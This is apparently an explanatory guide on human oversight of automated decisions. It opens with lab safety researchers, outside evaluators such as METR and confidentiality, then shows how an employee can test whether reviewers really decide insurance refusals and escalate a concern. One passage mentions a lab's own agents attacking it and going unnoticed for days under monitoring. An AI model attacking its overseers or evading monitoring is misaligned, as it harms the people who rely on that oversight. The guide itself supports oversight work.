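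In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and external ones. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluation. The researchers feared that the dismissals had already made their former colleagues less willing to speak.

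That could happen even if OpenAI was right about all three. An employee who knows only that a colleague lost his job over communications with METR cannot tell which communications were wrong. The cautious response is to say as little as possible to any evaluator, even about things the company wants the evaluator to know. A short note telling staff what the rule was and how someone had broken it, without names or technical details, would have reduced this effect.

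### Sharing with an evaluator or breaching confidentiality

Employees need to know what they may share with an approved evaluator and how. Suppose METR asks why a laboratory took days to notice an attack by its own agents. A researcher could provide the agents' logs, explain how the monitoring software works, or reveal that an unreleased training method makes the agents' reasoning harder to follow. The training method may explain the delay, but it may also be one of the company's most valuable secrets. If the laboratory has told staff only that they may talk to METR, the researcher won't know whether to mention it.

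Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the three researchers' letter. If so, he was trying to protect the company. But anyone who removes details has to decide which ones are sensitive, and a manager could later disagree. Approval in advance for each kind of material would have protected both him and OpenAI.

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn used a different safeguard. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data, including a private version of its risk report, and had the right to remove non-public information before publication. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information.

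METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

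METR disagreed with Anthropic even though the company had the right to remove information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR made this conclusion public with the company's knowledge, whereas an employee who reached it alone would have had to persuade a manager or risk breaching confidentiality by going elsewhere.

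Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and wants them to report incidents as well as check safety practices. If it does, more of its employees will have to decide what to tell an outsider who works in the same office. They would need written rules on what they may share, and someone who can answer quickly when the rules are unclear. That person should not be the manager whose project the evaluator is examining, because the manager could use a legitimate question about confidentiality to suppress criticism.

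METR has the technical knowledge to understand a complicated warning and may already have seen the systems involved, but as a private organisation it is not among SB 53's protected recipients. A researcher covered by that law who cannot get permission to speak to METR therefore has clearer protection for taking a warning about catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General than for explaining it to METR, even though the company invited METR in as an evaluator.

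## How an employee can check for and escalate an automated decision

An employee who suspects that no person is really making a decision can usually test this before reporting it. Most of the checks below come from regulators' guidance and need little more than arithmetic and access to some case files. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings, so there is little direct evidence of how well such checks work.

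The claims handler at the 40-employee travel insurer suspects that colleagues approve refusals without opening the files. Suppose five reviewers there handle 4,000 of the software's recommendations a week, 3,800 to pay a claim and 200 to refuse one.

### Who decided, and could they have said no?

The handler can start by asking four questions about a few recent refusals. These questions closely match the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful human involvement.

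| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The name on the record, and that person's account of the case | The person cannot explain the decision |
| When? | The times of the review and of the letter to the customer | The letter went out first |
| With what information? | The reviewer's screen | It shows a score but not the claim |
| Could they have said no? | The most recent overrides and what followed | Nobody remembers one |

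The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) has much longer lists of such questions. It suggests going through a case with a reviewer to see what the screen shows. A colleague who would resent being asked whether they read the files may be willing to show how they handle one.

Reviewers may also need information the software didn't have. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer who saw only the clocking-in times would have had no reason to reject the flag.

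A written policy doesn't reliably show whether reviewers can overrule the software. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Staff had the authority to change the result, but a trainer warned some of them not to, "because the Ministry will check it". *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes. The handler will therefore learn more by asking who last overrode the software, and what happened to them, than by reading the procedure.

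The Dutch document is a consultation draft from March 2025. The authority had issued its final guidelines by the end of July that year, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

### How many files could the reviewers have read?

Five reviewers each working 35 hours a week have 175 hours between them, an average of 157.5 seconds for each of 4,000 cases. If a file takes ten minutes to read, they can read at most 1,050 in a week, so they must have decided at least 2,950 cases without reading the whole file.

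The true number of files read is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or answers email. If reviewing fills four-fifths of the working week, the maximum drops to 840.

A manager is most likely to dispute the ten-minute figure, so the handler should measure how long cases take. The Dutch authority recommends estimating decision time by going through the process several times with reviewers, using made-up data if necessary. Timing 20 randomly chosen files would be a reasonable start. Some files, such as a claim for a single taxi fare, will be quick. If 3,000 of the cases take one minute and the other 1,000 take ten, the team needs about 217 hours, which is still more than it has. If the average is two minutes, the team has enough time.

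The total also does not show which files the reviewers read. They could read all 200 refusals in about 33 hours and approve the payments quickly, which would protect the customers with the most to lose. The approval log may show whether they do this, unless they read the files earlier or in another system.

### What an override rate can show

Reviewers who override 1 per cent of decisions may be catching every mistake if the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but they are catching at most a tenth of its mistakes if it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In general, if the software errs at a rate *e* and reviewers override a smaller share *o* of decisions, at least 1 − *o*/*e* of the errors get through.

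The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. If VioGén were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the officers could have caught every error. If it were wrong in 15 per cent, they would have missed at least two-thirds of its errors. The EDPS accepts that the agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises questions about whether officers were using their own judgement.

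A high override rate does not prove meaningful human control either, as the experiment with European recruiters and bankers showed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining why reviewers override decisions and how long they spend on reviews, and reading individual cases as well as counting them. In 2019, the UK regulator was concerned about reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

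To obtain that evidence, an organisation can require reviewers to give a reason when they agree with the software as well as when they disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with auditing a sample of the agreements. A useful reason cites something in the file, such as "the customer left the bag on the beach, and the policy excludes unattended luggage", whereas a reviewer could write "high risk score" without opening the file. If the same sentence appears in 50 cases, someone is probably copying and pasting it.

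### Test cases with known errors

An organisation can tell a good tool from inattentive reviewers more directly by giving the reviewers some cases with deliberately wrong recommendations. Both the Dutch authority and *Human review*, the ICO's guidance page for technical and compliance staff, suggest versions of this, which they call mystery shopping. In security screening, software already adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows operators whether they spotted each one.

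Suppose reviewers at the insurer override 1 per cent of recommendations, and the insurer mixes 50 test cases with wrong recommendations into a month's work. If the reviewers correct 45 of them, they are catching about 90 per cent of errors, which suggests that the software is wrong in about 1.1 per cent of real cases. If they correct only five, they are catching about 10 per cent of errors, which suggests that the software is wrong in about 10 per cent of real cases. Both estimates assume that reviewers seldom override correct recommendations. The insurer can check this by adding test cases in which the recommendation is right, since a reviewer who rejected everything would also catch every error.

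The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the software's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure for software security that would also work here. It divides the rate at which checkers miss a system's own errors by the rate at which they miss errors planted independently. If reviewers miss 20 per cent of the planted errors but 60 per cent of the software's own, the ratio is three, and the test makes them look much better than they are. Past mistakes found on appeal, with the customers' details changed, make good test cases because the software made them.

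The handler should not plant errors without permission. A false claim in a live system could trigger a real payment and would look like fraud. The manager responsible for the process should authorise the test, use invented customers and make sure that no result takes effect. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

A few test cases are weak evidence of how well one person reviews decisions. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors will miss at least two out of ten errors about a quarter of the time. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. It is therefore better to use the results to correct workloads, screens and training than to rank staff.

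Reviewers need to test a decision even when they feel confident about it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence of specific faults. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a clearer display of an agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In a claims office, a generic check might confirm that the form is complete. A more useful check would look for something that could make this particular refusal wrong, such as a police report that the software did not read.

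### How many cases to sample

The handler can also look for mistakes in finished cases. If a share *p* of decisions are wrong, a randomly chosen one is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 2 per cent, a sample of 150 cases will contain at least one error about 95 per cent of the time. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 25 hours, or five hours for each of five colleagues.

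*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a standard statistical result to AI-written drafts. If *k* checks find no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k*. This upper limit is about 2 per cent after 150 checks but more than 9 per cent after 30, so a manager who finds no errors in 30 files has not shown that the process is safe.

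A sample that does contain errors gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three errors in 150 cases is a rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 5.7 per cent.

The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the checker recognises every error. To get a random sample, the handler should number every case on the list and use a spreadsheet to pick numbers at random. Picking suspicious cases is a good way to find an example of an error, but it doesn't show how common errors are. If checkers notice only half the errors, the chance of finding at least one in the 150 cases falls to 78 per cent. They should therefore decide each case before looking at what the software recommended.

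Rejected cases need their own sample. Suppose ten of the insurer's 200 weekly refusals are wrong. A random sample of 150 from all 4,000 cases would include only seven or eight refusals on average, with less than a one-in-three chance of including a wrong one. A sample of 60 refusals would take ten hours to check and would have a more than 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong refusal. In hiring, a sample made up mostly of successful candidates could likewise miss unread rejections of the kind the ICO found.

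Cases that software passes as normal also need checking. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food assistance payments. When the AI was assumed to detect fewer errors, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25, because people could find errors that the AI had missed.

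Sampling finished cases comes too late to help the people whose cases went wrong. Under the ICO's draft guidance, such spot checks also do not count as human involvement in each decision. If the sample reveals a pattern of errors, the insurer has to look for everyone affected.

### Sharing the method with a team

A sample goes out of date when the software or the claims change, so the whole team needs to keep checking. A shared checklist helps people begin. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use one in training for that reason, but acknowledge the criticism that people may treat completed boxes as proof that nothing is wrong. To prevent this, they have groups discuss the questions. At the insurer, two reviewers could assess the same few files each week without seeing each other's answers, then discuss any they disagree on.

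The ICO's guidance recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them. That log covers only cases where a reviewer disagreed with the software, so the team also needs an error log for mistakes found through sampling, complaints or appeals. If reviewers correctly overrode the software 12 times in a month and other routes revealed 30 more errors, the reviewers caught at most 12 of 42, or 29 per cent. Each entry should give the case number, the software's recommendation, the right outcome, the evidence for it and what the insurer changed as a result. The error log may be short even when there are many errors, because customers may not complain if they do not know how or fear the consequences.

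Reviewers should see the software's actual error rate, taken from the logs, because their beliefs about the software affect how hard they check. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that were checking nine figures in each of a series of business briefs. When he told them the drafting system's true error rate, they let no wrong figures through. When he told them that it made a tenth as many errors as it did, they checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. People may behave differently, but a reviewer who has heard for years that the software is 99 per cent accurate has a similar reason to check less.

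None of this works if staff think objecting will harm them. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that everyday practice rests less on formal rules than on conventions that develop gradually among colleagues. A policy that allows overrides will therefore have little effect if the last person to use it got a warning, as Ms Smith did at Centrelink after raising concerns about false debts.

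Managers can change the convention by publicly backing people who object. They can thank a reviewer at the team meeting for stopping a batch of refusals, and lower the reviewer's targets to allow for the time it took. This matters most when the objection was reasonable but turned out to be wrong, because colleagues will learn from the manager's response whether they have to be certain before they speak up.

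### Whom to tell, and in what order

Unless there is a reason to skip a step, an employee can escalate a concern in this order:

1. **The process owner**, the manager responsible for how the software and the review work together. This person can often correct a fault the same day, or explain why it is not one.
2. **The line manager**, who can give the employee time to collect evidence and take the matter to someone more senior.
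3. **The data protection or risk officer**, who works outside the team and can ask for its records. The GDPR forbids organisations to tell a data protection officer how to do the job or to dismiss them for doing it. Several respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted these officers to help oversee human review, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.
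4. **The protected internal channel**, which should keep the employee's identity confidential and be independent of the managers involved.
5. **The regulator**, which can compel an organisation to answer.

The employee contacts the process owner before the line manager because the owner can change the process. In a small company they may be the same person, in which case the employee next contacts the data protection or risk officer.

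In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, an escalation path specifies triggers, named people and response times. The insurer could require that one wrongful refusal in the weekly sample be reported to the process owner within a day, and three to the risk officer as well. If the employee has no substantive answer after five working days, they move to the next step. Without a deadline, a manager can stop a concern by not replying, as happened to the outside legal advice on Robodebt.

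An employee should skip a step when:

- the person at that step designed the process, ordered the conduct or would be judging their own decision;
- someone may alter or delete the evidence after hearing of the concern;
- that person has already punished or ignored someone who raised the same problem;
- people face serious harm before that person is likely to act.

At Human Services, officials who had devised Robodebt drafted the reply to the legal objections to it, so writing to them again would have achieved little. In an urgent case, the employee can contact several people at once. A nurse who sees software blocking necessary medicine should first tell whoever can stop it that day, then send the written report.

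The law may set stricter conditions for reports made outside the organisation, and it may not protect every internal conversation, so an employee who fears retaliation should get legal advice before taking the first step if they can. Reporting to the regulator does not guarantee an investigation. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that the ICO faced a threat of legal action over claims that it was ignoring thousands of data protection complaints. A precise report about hundreds of decisions may have a better chance than a complaint about one, but the employee should keep the option of reporting internally where it is safe.

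### What a report should contain

A report should let someone who has never met the employee repeat the check. It should state:

- which process and which decisions it concerns, with dates;
- what the employee saw, separately from what they infer;
- how they chose the cases, how many they checked and how many were wrong;
- a few case numbers as examples;
- who is affected, how badly, and whether it is still happening;
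- which innocent explanations they have ruled out, and which they could not check;
- whom they have already told, and what those people replied;
- what they want the recipient to do, and by when.

The handler might write, "In the week of 9 November, five reviewers decided 4,000 cases. I timed 20 random files at an average of ten minutes each, so the team could have read at most 1,050. I also checked 60 random refused claims and found three that the policy covers. The case numbers are below. I do not know whether reviewers use another system as well. We state in our letters that a member of staff considered each claim. Please check the access logs and tell me by Friday whether we should keep sending refusals."

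The recipient can verify each number, and the wording does not accuse anyone of rubber-stamping. An angrier version would invite an argument about the handler's attitude, even if it were just as accurate. The handler should keep a dated copy somewhere the employer permits.

Confidentiality limits what the report should include. An internal recipient can open the files, so the handler can usually give case numbers and leave out customers' names and medical details. If an investigator needs more, the handler can say where the documents are and let the investigator collect them.

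The handler should use only the access they have for their job. Opening files out of curiosity, forwarding them to a personal account or pasting them into a public chatbot could breach customers' privacy and give the employer a separate reason to discipline the handler. If a random sample would include files the handler does not normally see, the process owner or data protection officer should approve it first. If asking for approval would alert the people involved, the handler can report the review-time calculation and the cases they have already handled, and leave the sampling to an investigator.

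### Who may pause the process

A reviewer should be able to hold a single case until they have read it. Stopping the whole process affects everyone waiting for a decision, so the organisation should name in advance who may stop it and who stands in when that person is away. The process owner is the natural choice, and the risk officer should be able to order a pause if the owner refuses. An employee without this authority should ask one of them for a pause and record when they asked. Switching off the software without permission could delay thousands of valid payments and distract from the original problem.

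An employee can pause an automated process without shutting it down. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an intervention, after which the automation resumes, from an emergency stop. For example, a driver who sees small children approaching can halt an automatic parking manoeuvre until they have passed. Similarly, when a system decides individual cases, people can reject one result or temporarily change a threshold.

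The insurer could keep paying claims and hold only the refusals for review. Reading 200 refusals takes about 33 hours, which leaves the five reviewers with 142 hours for the 3,800 payments, or 134 seconds each. Reading all 4,000 files would take 667 hours and need 20 reviewers. A manager who thinks the only alternative to the software is reading everything will be slow to stop it, so the handler should propose holding only the refusals.

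The ICO's guidance suggests planning for faults in advance. An organisation can set an acceptable error rate, switch to manual or partly manual decisions if errors exceed it, and agree how long this will last while developers fix the fault. Before automated decisions restart, someone should repeat the check that revealed the problem. If three in a sample of 60 refusals were wrong before the repair, finding none in a new sample of 60 would be encouraging, but the true error rate could still be nearly 5 per cent.

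### Will this produce too many false alarms?

Managers may object that encouraging every employee to question the software will flood the organisation with mistaken reports. Someone has to look into each report, and a risk officer who has read 50 baseless ones may skim the next. Herrmann also argues that making people permanently suspicious of AI adds needless work and makes the whole system perform worse.

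But investigating a concern usually takes little time. Suppose the insurer's staff raise 80 concerns a year and each takes an hour to examine. That is 80 hours of work, or a little over two weeks for one person. Suppose also that 76 of the concerns are unfounded, but one of the other four reveals that 5 per cent of refusals are wrong. Correcting the fault could spare about 520 customers a year from a wrongful refusal. The insurer may see less benefit in this than its customers do, because it keeps the money it wrongly refuses to pay.

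False alarms waste a lot of time when the organisation reacts to all of them in the same way. A single odd refusal is enough reason to open the file, while three wrong refusals in a random sample of 60 justify holding the rest until someone has read them. With regular samples and agreed triggers, reviewers also do not have to treat every recommendation as suspect. When a concern is mistaken, a short written explanation available to the whole team can save the next person from raising it again.

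An organisation that still receives too many reports can ask for more evidence, but it should test the new threshold first. Herrmann gives the example of a plant operator who is warned that a pump needs replacing. She might raise the threshold for such warnings, then check old cases to see whether the warnings that proved correct would still have appeared. The insurer could do the same with its old reports. If a rule requiring a sample of 60 files would have excluded the report from the colleague who first noticed a real fault from two odd letters, the rule is too strict for a first report.
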